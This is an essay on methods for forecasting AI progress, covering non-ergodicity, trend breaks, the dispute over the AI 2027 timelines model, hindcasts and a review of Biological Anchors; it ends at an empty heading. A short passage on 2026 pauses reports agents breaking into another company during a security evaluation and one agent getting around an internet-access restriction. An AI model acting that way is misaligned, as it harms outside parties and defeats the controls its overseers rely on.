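The economist Paul Davidson (not the Tom Davidson of the takeoff model) thought that a non-ergodic economy made probability forecasts unreliable in principle. In an interview, Naked Capitalism's *Navigating Global Prosperity* (2012), he said that estimating future probabilities properly would require a sample from the future, which nobody can draw. He said mainstream economists get around this by assuming that one unchanging probability distribution governs the past, present and future, so that past data can stand in for future data. He called this assumption the ergodic axiom and rejected it. In INET's *A Response to John Kay's Essay on the State of Economics*, he argued that people and governments create the future by what they do today, so past frequencies can't provide reliable probabilities. *Can future systemic financial risks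 be quantified?* (Davidson, 2009) concludes that waves of defaults can happen but that nobody can ever predict them.

The random walk is a good counterexample to his claim, which would imply that the percentages from a Monte Carlo simulation of AI progress mean very little. A random walk is non-ergodic, but if each step is +1 or −1 with equal chance, its position after 100 steps has an expected value of zero and a standard deviation of 10. A forecaster can state the probability of each position in advance and check it against many walks. Farmer and Lafond's model of technology costs is also a random walk, with a trend added, and it predicted roughly how forecast errors grow with lead time.

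O'Donnell (2014), who shares Davidson's emphasis on uncertainty, calls his approach untenable in *A critique of the ergodic/nonergodic approach to uncertainty* and prefers to explain uncertainty by the limits of human abilities. Davidson's stronger point is that the distribution of the steps can change, which no amount of past data can rule out. This is a reason to trust a forecast less as its lead time grows, but a forecast of next year's chip supply can still be good.

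Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, apply ergodicity to AI itself. They argue that human intelligence and its surroundings are non-ergodic, so training data can never represent the situations a system will meet later, and that artificial general intelligence is therefore impossible. They are right that good results on training data don't guarantee good results once the distribution changes. But this doesn't prove that a system will fail, and AI systems often cope with data unlike their training data. Their argument also doesn't help estimate when a narrower milestone such as automated coding will arrive, because it is about whether artificial general intelligence can exist.

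No well-known forecast of AI progress seems to come with a test for ergodicity, though for many models the result would be obvious. For example, a model is non-ergodic by design if each run draws a growth rate at the start and keeps it, because the run's long-run average growth is then that rate rather than the average over all runs. This is harmless as long as readers understand that the spread across runs represents the modeller's ignorance about one history.

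### When a trend breaks

Astral Codex Ten counts only two clear breaks in AI trends so far, one in the size of training runs around 2010 and one in task horizons around 2024. The second coincided with the arrival of systems that use more computation while working on an answer.

The first break was in training compute, which Jaime Sevilla and colleagues estimated in 2022 had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months afterwards. Someone who extended the old trend from 2010 would have expected a 64-fold increase over the next ten years. At the new rate, the increase was about a million-fold, or 16,000 times as much. The second break was smaller. Over three years, METR's trend since 2023 produces task horizons about seven times as long as its slower trend since 2019.

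Two breaks in 16 years suggest about one every eight years. If breaks arrive at random at that rate, there is a 54% chance of no break in the next five years and a 29% chance of none in the next ten. These figures are very rough, because two events are also compatible with a rate of one every two years or one every sixty. The two breaks also affected different measures, so a forecaster who cares about only one measure may have seen just one break, or none.

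Astral Codex Ten quotes Marius Hobbhahn, of the AI evaluation company Apollo Research, making a related criticism of Biological Anchors. He thought the model was overconfident because it used single fixed values for inputs such as algorithmic efficiency when it should have used distributions that change over time.

Even one possible change in the growth rate can make a forecast much less certain. The steady-growth toy model originally gave an answer of 8.6 years. If we allow at most one break, at a random time with an average wait of eight years, after which the time per tenfold gain either halves or doubles with equal chance, the median stays at 8.6 years but the 80% range runs from 5.2 to 15.4 years. All of that spread comes from the possible break, because the calculation treats today's growth rate as known exactly.

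### Policies and forecasts that change behaviour

In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas made an argument now called the Lucas critique: relationships estimated under one policy may not hold under another, because people change their decisions when the rules change. For example, a modeller might use past data to estimate how much more AI companies spend on training when their revenue rises. If a government then required a licence for training runs above a certain size, companies might split their work into smaller runs, move it abroad, or hurry to finish before the law took effect. The modeller couldn't tell from the old estimate which of these they would do.

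Lucas's remedy was to model the decisions themselves. *GATE* partly does this, but it assumes a planner who foresees everything, so its simulated response to a new law would probably be smoother than that of real companies.

People also respond to forecasts. Gordon Moore's observation about the growing number of components on a chip became a target for the semiconductor industry. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore calling it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because companies knew they would fall behind if they didn't keep up. The industry's official roadmaps used the trend as a baseline for planning. The trend's long record therefore partly reflects coordination, and may exaggerate how steady a trend would be without a shared target.

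An AI forecast could make advanced AI arrive sooner by attracting money and researchers, or later by alarming regulators. Suppose it would arrive in ten years if everyone expected ten, but a forecaster mistakenly announces five. If companies hurry in response, and each year cut from the forecast brings AI 0.3 years closer, it arrives after 8.5 years and the forecaster's error shrinks from 5 years to 3.5. If the forecast leads to restrictions instead, and each year cut delays AI by 0.3 years, it arrives after 11.5 years and the error grows to 6.5. In both cases, a forecast of ten years would remain correct after people reacted to it. A forecaster could look for such a date if they knew how strongly people would react, but that is hard to estimate.

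### The pauses of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused some reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until 28 August. In September, after another agent got around a restriction on internet access, OpenAI said it would pause any training, evaluation or other use of its most capable models that involved tools, according to the Press Trust of India. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, then reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after internal safety tests.

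The growth equations in Kwa's model, *GATE* and the AI Futures Model have no term for such decisions. A two-week pause hardly affects a forecast measured in years. A longer one might, depending on the competition. If the leading company stops for six months and its nearest rival is three months behind, the date when some company reaches a milestone moves by at most three months. METR's November estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests that a pause at one company doesn't necessarily slow the others.

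Shelving a release affects public data on AI progress more than it affects the technology. The company can still use the system internally, but outsiders can't test it and customers can't pay for it. A forecaster who relies on public benchmarks and revenue might infer a slowdown that hasn't happened inside the company.

OpenAI's pauses followed incidents that only quite capable agents could have caused. If that pattern continues, faster progress will lead to more pauses, which would partly offset research feedback. A modeller could include this by making the yearly chance of a pause rise with capability, although a few months of events at one company are a poor basis for choosing the numbers.

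### Building change into a forecast

The simulation can include breaks directly when their historical frequency is roughly known, as in the calculation with one break. Political decisions are harder to treat as random events, so it often makes more sense to make a separate forecast for each possible decision. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking how timelines would change under different investment, strategic or diplomatic scenarios, because officials can't tell from a probability alone what their choices would accomplish.

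The think tank Centre for Future Generations built a set of AI scenarios in this way, finishing in April 2025. It started with 25 factors and kept nine, each with a yes-or-no answer, which gave 512 possible combinations. One factor was whether AI could speed up AI research at least threefold. Another was whether at least 20 countries or regions, including the US, the EU and China, would adopt a binding agreement restricting the most powerful models. The team discarded the combinations it found inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant, and grouped the rest into about ten types.

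The team set aside several factors, including the possibility that a company crosses a safety threshold that should in theory force it to pause. The team was unsure whether the company would find a way to carry on. It also dropped some plausible combinations that were less useful to policymakers, so the remaining scenarios can't serve as a complete list of possibilities with probabilities attached.

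A forecaster who does want an overall probability can combine conditional ones. If automated coding has a 70% chance of arriving by 2030 without an international agreement and 20% with one, and the agreement has a 15% chance, the overall probability is

0.85 × 70% + 0.15 × 20% = 62.5%

Two people who disagree about the politics can then still agree about the technology. But governments are more likely to sign an agreement restricting AI if it is already advancing alarmingly fast, so the simulated histories that contain an agreement may also be those with the fastest early progress. To estimate the agreement's effect, the modeller should run every history twice, with and without the restriction, and compare the dates.

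Forecasters can also decide in advance what would make them re-estimate the model. Sarma and colleagues suggest that assumptions behind long timelines would need revision if AI could independently complete software projects that take several weeks, or if it substantially automated more than half of AI research. Forecasters could also set a numerical trigger, such as a measurement outside the model's predicted range.

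Such triggers take time to work. If the doubling time of task horizons drops from 196 days to 131, then after a year horizons will be 1.9 times as long as the old trend predicts. If a single measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5 and the starting level is known, the gap takes about 15 months to reach two standard deviations. A more sensitive trigger would react sooner but cause more false alarms. Even at two standard deviations, a forecaster who watches 20 independent indicators has about a 61% chance of at least one false alarm.

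## Checking whether the equations are wrong

Structural error is the error that remains even with the best possible inputs. A modeller can look for it long before a measurement falls outside the predicted range. Monte Carlo runs won't find it, because every run uses the same equations.

Widening a model's input ranges doesn't account for errors in its equations. Suppose task horizons keep growing quickly and then level off at one month because developers can't find a way to train on longer tasks. A model with a constant doubling time can't produce that history, whatever doubling time it uses. A very long doubling time keeps task horizons below a month for decades, but gets the fast early growth wrong. The modeller could widen the range of doubling times until the forecast date might be almost anything, and the model would still give this history no probability.

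Better checks are fitting rival equations to the same data and seeing where their forecasts diverge, removing components one at a time, having outsiders rerun the code, and comparing independent models on the same question. The public dispute over the model behind *AI 2027* is the best example so far because it involved nearly all of these checks.

### The April 2025 model

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, tried to predict when a company would have a superhuman coder. They define this as the point when the company could use 5% of its compute to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has research engineers, with each agent doing coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer.

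Their simpler method extended METR's trend, starting from a task horizon of 15 minutes at 80% success in early 2025 and doubling it every 4.5 months (80% range 2.5 to 9). Nikola Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need a task horizon of 1.5 months. Lifland's median estimate was 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. The model then added a few months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, and sped up the whole process to account for AI's help with research.

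Lifland gave a 45% probability to a constant doubling time and another 45% to a faster-than-exponential curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. (The last 10% went to doublings that get slower.) On the faster curve, n doublings take

T × (1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

where T is the length of the first. With T = 4.5 months, the total can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings it includes. Leaving out AI's help with research, Lifland's threshold takes 73 months to reach with constant doublings and 37 months on the faster curve. For Jurkovic's threshold, the figures are 45 and 29 months. The two thresholds differ by a factor of 80, but on the faster curve that makes a difference of less than eight months.

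This method gave both men a median of 2027. They preferred a second method, which started from the date when AI would match the best humans on RE-Bench, METR's set of research-engineering tasks. It then added estimates of how long AI would take to overcome each remaining difficulty, such as working with large codebases. Lifland's median was 2028 and Jurkovic's 2027, but three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch got 2032 using the same method. So different inputs to the same equations moved the median by up to five years.

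### Rival curves through the same points

In June 2025, a computational physicist who writes under the name titotal published a long critique of the model, mostly of its first method. One objection was that the doubling times on the faster curve add up to a fixed total, so the task horizon becomes infinite on a date that doesn't depend on where it starts. When another reader changed the starting task horizon in the code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, the most likely date for a superhuman coder was still mid-2026, although the median moved to 2035. By the formula above, lowering the start by a factor of 60 billion delays reaching Lifland's threshold by only eight months.

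To show how little the data constrained the curve's shape, titotal fitted two curves, each with three adjustable numbers, to METR's 11 data points. The first was the faster-than-exponential curve, in which each doubling took about 8% less time than the last. In the second, the logarithm of the task horizon was a quadratic function of time. Both fitted about equally well, but by 2030 the first gave an infinite task horizon and the second gave a horizon of a few months.

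The critique went on to list six curves that someone could defend with plausible arguments about which data to trust. These are the dates at which they reach the two forecasters' thresholds:

| Curve | 1.5 months | 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | mid-2026 | mid-2026 |
| April 2025 model, faster curve | mid-2026 | end of 2026 |
| Exponential, at the 2024–25 pace | mid-2027 | mid-2029 |
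| Quadratic logarithm | mid-2029 | mid-2031 |
| Exponential, at the pace since 2019 | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levels off at 10 hours | never | never |

The critic endorsed none of the curves. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (2025) agrees that many curves fit and welcomes this part of the critique, but defends the faster curve on theoretical grounds. It argues that an AI that is better than people at tasks of every length has an infinite task horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible with finite effective compute, the horizon must at some point grow faster than exponentially. It also argues that tasks of 1,000 and 2,000 years require much the same skills, so later doublings of the horizon should be easier. On reflection, the forecasters thought the 45% probability they had given the faster curve was too low.

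Part of this disagreement is about what a task horizon measures. The AI Futures Project treats it as relative to people, so an infinite task horizon means only that the AI can do whatever people can do, however long it takes them. Someone who thinks it measures the difficulty of the task will find an infinite horizon absurd. If the horizon is relative to people, the argument that the trend will eventually bend upward seems sound to me, but it doesn't imply that the bend has begun, or that each doubling should be 10% shorter than the last rather than 2% or 30%.

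Future measurements can show whether growth is exponential or follows the faster curve before the forecast date. If both curves start with a doubling time of 4.5 months, their task horizons differ by a factor of 1.2 after one year. After 20 months they differ by a factor of 2.2, about two standard deviations if a single measurement is typically off by a factor of 1.5. That would leave about 17 months before the faster curve reached Lifland's threshold. But an exponential with a slightly shorter doubling time would stay close to the faster curve for longer, so the warning time could be much shorter.

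### Removing components and reading the code

Removing a component and rerunning the model shows how much the forecast depends on it. According to the AI Futures Project, the April 2025 model, using median inputs, forecast January 2027 with the faster curve and September 2028 without it. When titotal removed AI's help with research from the second method, Lifland's median moved four years later but the most likely date hardly changed, so comparing only the most likely dates would have missed the effect.

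The write-up also fitted an S-shaped curve to RE-Bench scores, which put the date of matching the best humans in 2026, but the simulation's code contained no such fit. Instead, each forecaster had entered a range of dates by hand, and Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031. The write-up did list these ranges, as titotal later acknowledged, but a reader could easily think the fitted curve had produced them. Lifland and Kokotajlo defended adjusting a fit by judgement, but conceded that the RE-Bench step was partly left over from an earlier version and perhaps shouldn't have been there.

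The forecasters had the stronger argument about the fit itself. A curve with a freely fitted ceiling levelled off at about the current score, which implied that AI would never match the best humans on RE-Bench. But METR's reference solutions already scored about twice as high, so the fitted ceiling was too low.

A widely shared graph also didn't match the model. Its caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, while the code used 10%. Lifland compared the graph with actual runs and agreed that it wasn't representative.

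Running the model backwards exposed a more consequential mistake. The code set AI's current speed-up of research at about 1.1 times and increased it towards a much higher value by the time a superhuman coder arrives. For 2022, this gave a speed-up of about 0.6, which would mean AI was slowing research down. But Jurkovic estimated that AI had made algorithmic progress 3% to 30% faster between 2022 and 2024.

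The cause was a bug. Lifland and Jurkovic had meant the excess over 1 to grow exponentially. Halfway from a speed-up of 1.1 to one of 8.5, that gives

1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

But the code applied exponential growth to the whole speed-up and got 1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06. The intended formula applies it only to the part of the speed-up above 1. That part stays positive however far back the model runs, so the speed-up can never go below 1. Fixing the bug moved the median about nine months later. It also made the faster curve fit past task horizons much better, though the exponential version fitted worse. The AI Futures Project called the better fit lucky, since nobody had run the model backwards before publication.

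Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique wouldn't significantly change their median, but Lifland soon added that it might. The team made corrections prompted by titotal and another outsider, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller ones of its own. After these changes, Lifland's median under the first method moved from August 2027 to November 2029, and the probability of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The project paid each critic $500.

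The two sides still disagree about what such a model is good for. In titotal's view, people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that lacks both strong theoretical support and validation against data, and should choose plans that work under extreme uncertainty. The forecasters reply that someone deciding whether to go to law school is already relying on some guess about AI, and that intuition plus a flawed model is better than intuition alone. That is a fair defence of building the model, but it doesn't justify taking its percentages at face value. Corrections that move a median by 27 months suggest that the remaining mistakes could also shift it by years.

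### Equations, data and judgement

With median inputs, the December 2025 AI Futures Model forecast a superhuman coder 3.25 years later than the old model did with exponential growth, and about five years later than the old model did with faster-than-exponential growth. The AI Futures Project attributed about three of those five years to the old equations, which overstated how much AI helps with research and left out the compute that experiments need. Slower assumed growth in compute and staff added another year. Other changes to inputs added the last year, including 0.6 years because task horizons at 80% success had grown more slowly than expected.

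The April 2026 update had different causes. The AI Futures Project switched to METR's new set of tasks and added three newly tested AI systems. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Lifland cut his to 4.5. Kokotajlo also lowered the task horizon he thought automated coding required from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. If every doubling takes the same time, the lower threshold brings the forecast forward by about six months, while the shorter doubling time brings it forward by 15 months over ten doublings. Lifland's median moved about as much as Kokotajlo's, and the update mentions no change to Lifland's threshold. The new data therefore probably mattered more than Kokotajlo's lower threshold.

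| Revision | Forecast | Change | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the 2025 critiques | Lifland's model median | 27 months later | Equations and code |
| December 2025 | Model with median inputs | 5 years later | Equations 3 years, inputs 2 |
| April 2026 | Kokotajlo's median | About 1.5 years earlier | Data, some judgement |
| August 2026 | Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians | Slightly earlier | New measures and inputs |

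The changes can't be added up. The first two rows concern a superhuman coder and the last two concern automated coding, and the changes overlap because the December model replaced one that still contained the bug.

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project found another structural error. The model's estimate of how much effective compute it takes to lengthen task horizons was based on the assumption that AI was not already speeding up progress, but its forecasts included AI's help. The estimate was therefore too low, which made the forecast dates too early. The error was small while AI contributed little to research, and grew as AI contributed more.

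The forecasters' views changed much more before they had any of these models than afterwards. According to the AI Futures Project, Lifland's median date for AI that matches top experts at nearly everything moved from 2060 in 2021 to 2050 in July 2022, after he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks. By January 2024 it was 2038. Early results from the April 2025 model helped bring it to 2032, and corrections and the new model then pushed it back to 2035. Kokotajlo's median moved from roughly 2050 in early 2020 to 2030 later that year, and to 2027 in 2022. By January 2026 it had moved back to the end of 2030.

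### A simpler model with some of the same inputs

METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* tests whether the forecast depends on the AI Futures Model's complexity. Kwa reduced its 33 parameters to eight and left out both task horizons and research taste. His version of Jones's equation for software efficiency, S, is

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

where L is human labour, C is compute and f is the share of research tasks that AI can do. Kwa assumed that f was between 25% and 50% in January 2026, which means AI was making researchers between 1.3 and 2 times as productive.

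The median date for 99% automation was around 2032, and a hand calculation gives nearly the same date. Using the middle of Kwa's ranges for today's level of automation and for how fast capability turns into automation, getting to 99% requires about 6.3 orders of magnitude more effective compute. At his starting rate of 13-fold growth a year, that takes 5.7 years, until late 2031. The calculation leaves out research feedback, the increasing difficulty of finding ideas and the slowdown in chips, so those effects must roughly cancel in the median case.

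The speed at which capability turns into automation matters much more. Moving it from one end of Kwa's range to the other shifts the date in the same calculation from early 2029 to mid-2034. Nobody has measured this speed well, and Kwa suggests estimating it by repeating studies of how much AI speeds up programmers.

The agreement between Kwa's model and the AI Futures Model is good evidence that the AI Futures Model's dates don't depend entirely on a faster-than-exponential curve for task horizons. It is weaker evidence that the dates are right, because the models share assumptions. Kwa borrowed some of his input ranges and used a compute curve that approximates the AI Futures Model's after 2030, and both models use Jones's equation and an S-shaped automation curve. If two models each typically miss by three years and their errors are independent, their average typically misses by 2.1 years.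 If their errors have a correlation of 0.8, the average typically misses by 2.8 years, which is only slightly better than one model alone.

Kwa concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. He bases this on his experience with variations of the AI Futures Model, which is a narrow sample. A more independent check would use different data and different equations to forecast the same milestone under the same policy assumptions.

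### When a tiny error in the equations is enough

Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley, Hailiang Du and Leonard Smith made a more general claim in *Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (2014). They argued that even a very small structural error can make probability forecasts from a nonlinear model seriously misleading. In their example, a forecaster models a fish population with the chaotic logistic map, in which x becomes 4x(1 − x) each step. The real population follows the same rule multiplied by

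0.98 + 0.08 × x(1 − x)

The two rules never differ by more than 0.005 in a single step, but after eight steps from x = 0.2, the model gives 0.40 and the real value is 0.93. Running the model from thousands of slightly different starting points doesn't help, because every run uses the wrong rule. The resulting probabilities can be precise but wrong, and anyone who accepts bets at those odds can expect to lose money.

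The philosophers Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied in 2016 that one chosen example doesn't show how common the problem is. They added that climate scientists mostly ask how long-run statistics respond to a change, not where a chaotic path will be after eight steps. In 2019 Winsberg, Lukas Nabergall and Alejandro Navas argued that the mathematics Frigg and his co-authors relied on doesn't show that small structural errors usually have such effects.

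For smooth growth models of AI, the reply seems more relevant than the example. If effective compute grows fivefold a year and the equation is wrong by 0.5% each year, the error after ten years is only about 5%, because nothing in the model doubles it at every step. That shifts the forecast date by less than two weeks. The danger for AI forecasts is that quite different equations can look almost the same over the available data, as titotal's two fitted curves did. The warning from Frigg and his co-authors would apply more directly to a model with chaotic investment cycles or competition between companies.

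### Whether more detail helps

If a model leaves out a component that would delay the milestone by b years, its forecast is b years too early. If the modeller includes the component but typically misjudges its effect by s years, the forecast is typically off by s years instead. Including it therefore improves the forecast only when s is smaller than b. Judged against the new model, the old forecast was about a year too early because it left out experiment compute, so including it was worthwhile if the modellers could estimate its effect to within a year.

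An uncertain component may still belong in the model, because leaving it out makes the range of dates too narrow. When Kokotajlo replaced the faster-than-exponential curve with an exponential one, keeping his December 2025 inputs, the forecast date for automated coding moved five years later, to 2034. A model with only one of the curves hides that five-year difference. A modeller who can't choose between them could show the two results separately, which would be more informative than one blended median.

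Titotal objected that a model with six or more adjustable numbers could fit almost anything when there are only 11 data points. This is slightly unfair to the AI Futures Project, which takes many of its inputs from other evidence rather than fitting them all to METR's trend. But when the evidence for an input is weak, the modeller still has to choose a value, and could choose one that moves the result towards a date that already seems plausible. There are more opportunities to do this in a model with 33 inputs than in one with eight.

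Testing models against data from before 2026 could in principle show which details improve their forecasts. Kwa wanted to test his model that way but thought it probably wasn't feasible. AI automated very little research before 2025, so the older data contain almost no trace of the effect these models were built to predict.

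## Validating the model against what happened

Modellers can use older data to test much of a model, though not research feedback. They can check whether trends in spending, chips and algorithms matched its predictions, years before anyone finds out whether its headline date was right.

### Running a hindcast

The modeller first freezes the equations, input ranges and code, along with a dated copy of the data to keep out later knowledge. A hindcast from 2020, for example, should use only what researchers had published about algorithmic progress by then, which was very little. METR introduced the task-horizon measure in 2025 and worked out the earlier values afterwards, so a forecaster in 2020 couldn't have extended that trend.

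The modeller then runs the frozen model from several past dates, because a single starting date might fall just before an unusual year, and compares each run with the years that followed. Starting dates close together add little evidence, since five-year hindcasts from 2020 and 2021 share four of their five years. METR's record covers about seven years, so it allows seven separate tests of a one-year forecast but only one of a five-year forecast. Farmer and Lafond could test longer lead times because they pooled the histories of 53 technologies.

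Until the headline date can be checked, the modeller can score the inputs, such as the size of the largest training run, and intermediate outputs, such as the share of research tasks that AI can do. When Davidson's model was new, Kokotajlo ran it with his own inputs, and it predicted that AI would automate 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026. So far, both numbers fit later estimates. One put the share at 1% to 10% for the systems of late 2024, and Kwa assumed 25% to 50% for January 2026. But these estimates are also forecasters' guesses, and nobody has measured the share directly.

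The next check is how often outcomes fall inside the stated ranges. If a model gives 80% ranges for 20 quantities, about 16 outcomes should land inside them. If only 11 do, the ranges are almost certainly too narrow, because bad luck alone would produce 11 or fewer only 1% of the time. That 1% figure assumes the outcomes are independent. But AI companies' spending, revenue and chip orders all rise in the same boom, so 20 such quantities may provide no more evidence than a few independent ones.

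A forecaster can always pass that check by giving enormous ranges. An interval score prevents this by penalising width as well as misses. For an 80% range, the score is

width of the range + 10 × distance by which the outcome missed it

and lower is better. Forecasters who want a good score do best by stating the range they really believe.

Finally, the modeller publishes all the results, including the poor ones, before revising the model. Otherwise readers can't tell whether a later version fits better because its equations improved or because its builders already knew the outcomes.

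### Why a good fit to the past can mean little

The people who build a model of AI progress have usually lived through the period they test it on. If they try 20 equations, and each has a 10% chance of matching the record by luck, the chance that at least one matches is 88%. This can happen without any dishonesty, because dropping equations that fail to fit is a normal part of building a model.

The AI Futures Project chose its curves for task horizons after growth had sped up in 2024, so if its model reproduces that acceleration, this is only weak evidence for the equations. Stronger evidence would have to come from data that played no part in choosing them. Modellers in other fields often set aside some historical data for this purpose, but AI modellers already know about major events such as the release of ChatGPT, and it is hard to keep that knowledge from influencing their choices.

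An old published forecast is a better test of a model than a new hindcast over the same years. Cotra, for example, fixed the inputs to Biological Anchors in 2020, before most of the growth she was trying to predict.

### Biological Anchors after six years

Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, reviewed Cotra's forecast for Astral Codex Ten in 2026. He relied on a 2025 report card by John Crox, which compared the inputs to Davidson's model with newer data from Epoch AI. According to Alexander, Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold.

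The two growth rates, 3.6-fold and 10.7-fold a year, differ by a factor of almost 3, which compounds to about 230 over five years. Cotra's model had roughly twelve orders of magnitude to cover, which takes 21.6 years at the slower rate and 11.7 years at the faster one.

The 3.6 figure needs care because Alexander's review also gives it as the actual growth of physical compute. Crox himself put effective compute growth in Davidson's original settings at about 2.5-fold a year. The table shows both versions of the forecast. I calculated its first figure from the two below it.

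| | Forecast, per Alexander | Davidson's settings, per Crox | Epoch AI's data, per Alexander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical compute, yearly factor | 2.8 | about 2 | 3.6 |
| Algorithms, yearly factor | 1.3 | about 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Effective compute, yearly factor | 3.6 | 2.5 | 10.7 |
| Years to grow by 12 orders of magnitude | 21.6 | 30.2 | 11.7 |

With Crox's figure, the five-year gap is a factor of about 1,400 instead of 230. Steady growth of 2.5-fold from 2020 also leads to 2050, Cotra's median, while 3.6-fold leads to about 2041. These dates don't show which number is right for her model, because her growth rates changed over time. Algorithms were the larger error with both figures, accounting for about three quarters of the gap (on a logarithmic scale) with Alexander's and about 60% with Crox's.

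Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on. Her main source was a 2020 paper by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The amount had fallen 44-fold in seven years, halving about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can't directly optimise a system that nobody has built yet.

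That adjustment was reasonable, but it went in the wrong direction. If she had used her source's rate unadjusted, the 21.6 years would have been 18. If she had used Epoch AI's later estimate of 3.0 and changed nothing else, they would have been 13. So most of the error came from the source, not her adjustment. Alexander's explanation is that matching AlexNet had become an easy task with few improvements left to find, while algorithms for the most advanced systems still had a lot of room to improve.

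Another reason may be that the largest past algorithmic advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate, as a University of Chicago team reports in a guest article for Epoch AI. If that is right, a study of small image classifiers would miss many of them. Forecasters also couldn't score compute and algorithms as two separate inputs, because part of the algorithmic gain would have come from having more compute.

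### Would wider ranges have helped?

Alexander thinks that if Cotra had used distributions, as Hobbhahn wanted, a formal sensitivity analysis might have shown that algorithmic progress was crucial and made very early dates look more likely. Cotra's actual model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as today's typical median.

But the distribution would have had to extend well beyond the published evidence to include the outcome. Besides the 16-month figure, Cotra had a summary of an older study of six fields, which suggested halving times of 13 to 36 months. Epoch AI's threefold yearly improvement is equivalent to a halving time of under 8 months. If she had used 13 to 36 months as an 80% range, the outcome would still have fallen outside it.

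Her range of 0.10 to 0.28 orders of magnitude a year would have given her an interval score of about 2.2 (lower is better), because the outcome was 0.48. A much wider range, from 1.2-fold to 4-fold a year, would have scored 0.5. She had good reason to choose a wide range, since her evidence was one study of an old image classifier and a second-hand summary of another paper.

The blogger Nostalgebraist noticed the problem without formal analysis. He argued that the seemingly complicated model depended on one or two inputs, and mentioned in passing that the algorithmic forecast was based on a single paper about image classifiers. His main complaint was about Moore's law, which turned out to matter much less.

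### How much of the model survives

Alexander defends Biological Anchors as a largely sound model spoiled by one bad input. Some of his readers objected that Cotra may have chosen her inputs to fit a conclusion. They suggested that if she had used a faster rate of algorithmic progress in 2020, the resulting early date would have seemed so odd that she would have adjusted other inputs until it looked respectable. Alexander answered that she had little freedom to choose the rate because only one relevant study was available. But when she moved her median to 2040 in 2022, she gave about five reasons, and none of them was simply faster algorithmic progress. So she had some freedom in other parts of the model.

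Guessing at motives can't settle this, and there is no sign that Cotra reported anything but her honest views. A modeller can guard against the problem by writing down every input before calculating a date.

Critics also doubt that one of the anchors, the computation done by every animal brain in evolutionary history (most of it in nematode worms), is relevant to training an AI. Alexander points out that the highest and lowest anchors roughly cancel, so dropping them barely changes the forecast, but averaging doesn't help if some of the methods are irrelevant.

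We can't yet tell from the record which of them is right. We can check how fast effective compute grew, but we won't know how much of it transformative AI needs until someone builds it. If effective compute grows 10.7-fold a year, each order of magnitude in that requirement shifts the forecast date by nearly a year.

Yudkowsky, who rejected the whole method, expected AI well before 2050 and currently looks closer to the truth. But he deliberately avoided naming a year, so only the direction of his forecast can be scored.

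### Rerunning Davidson's model

Alexander writes that Davidson's model gives 2030 when Crox reruns it with Epoch AI's numbers. This makes the model look better than Crox's own account does, because he changed two things:

| Change to Davidson's model | Full automation |
|---|---|
| None | 2040 |
| Epoch AI's growth rates | late 2034 |
| Lower training requirement | 2032 |
| Both | late 2028 |

The growth rates came from data, but the lower training requirement came mostly from Crox's judgement. He guessed that the AI systems of late 2024 could do about 2.5% of AI research tasks, and he put their effective compute at about 10^27 FLOP. Davidson had assumed that going from 1% to 100% of tasks takes six orders of magnitude more compute. Crox therefore arrived at a requirement of about 2 × 10^32 FLOP, almost four orders of magnitude below Davidson's 10^36.

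The measured inputs moved the date by five or six years, and a guess about current abilities moved it by about six more. The 2030 date in Crox's summary is an average over scenarios whose dates ranged from 2026 to 2035, most of which also assumed that growth would slow down. He calculated those scenarios in a spreadsheet that left out most of the model's feedback.

Davidson's 20% milestone offers an earlier test of these settings. The model forecasts it for 2036 with the original settings and for 2026 with Crox's, so a measurement in the next few years could distinguish between the two.

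### Grading AI 2027

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the quantitative predictions that *AI 2027* had made for 2025 with what had happened. It estimated that overall progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and later revised that figure to nearer 75%.

At 65% of the scenario's pace, a year of its events takes about 18 months, and at 75% it takes 16. The scenario has a superhuman coder in March 2027, 23 months after publication. That coder would instead arrive in March 2028 at 65% of the pace, or about November 2027 at 75%.

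A pace below 100% isn't very surprising, because the story followed its authors' most likely year, and both Kokotajlo and Lifland had later medians. The grade also covers less than a year, all of it before AI was expected to speed up research much. As in the feedback toy model, one year's growth is weak evidence of how strong the feedback is, so a scenario could get 2025 exactly right and still be badly wrong about 2027. Stretching the dates by a constant factor also assumes the pace won't change, and METR's November estimate for Anthropic suggests it already has.

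The group deserves credit for publishing a grade that showed events moving more slowly than its scenario predicted. Having someone else do the grading would be even better, since the result depends on which predictions the grader counts and how much weight each one gets.

### When the measurements run out

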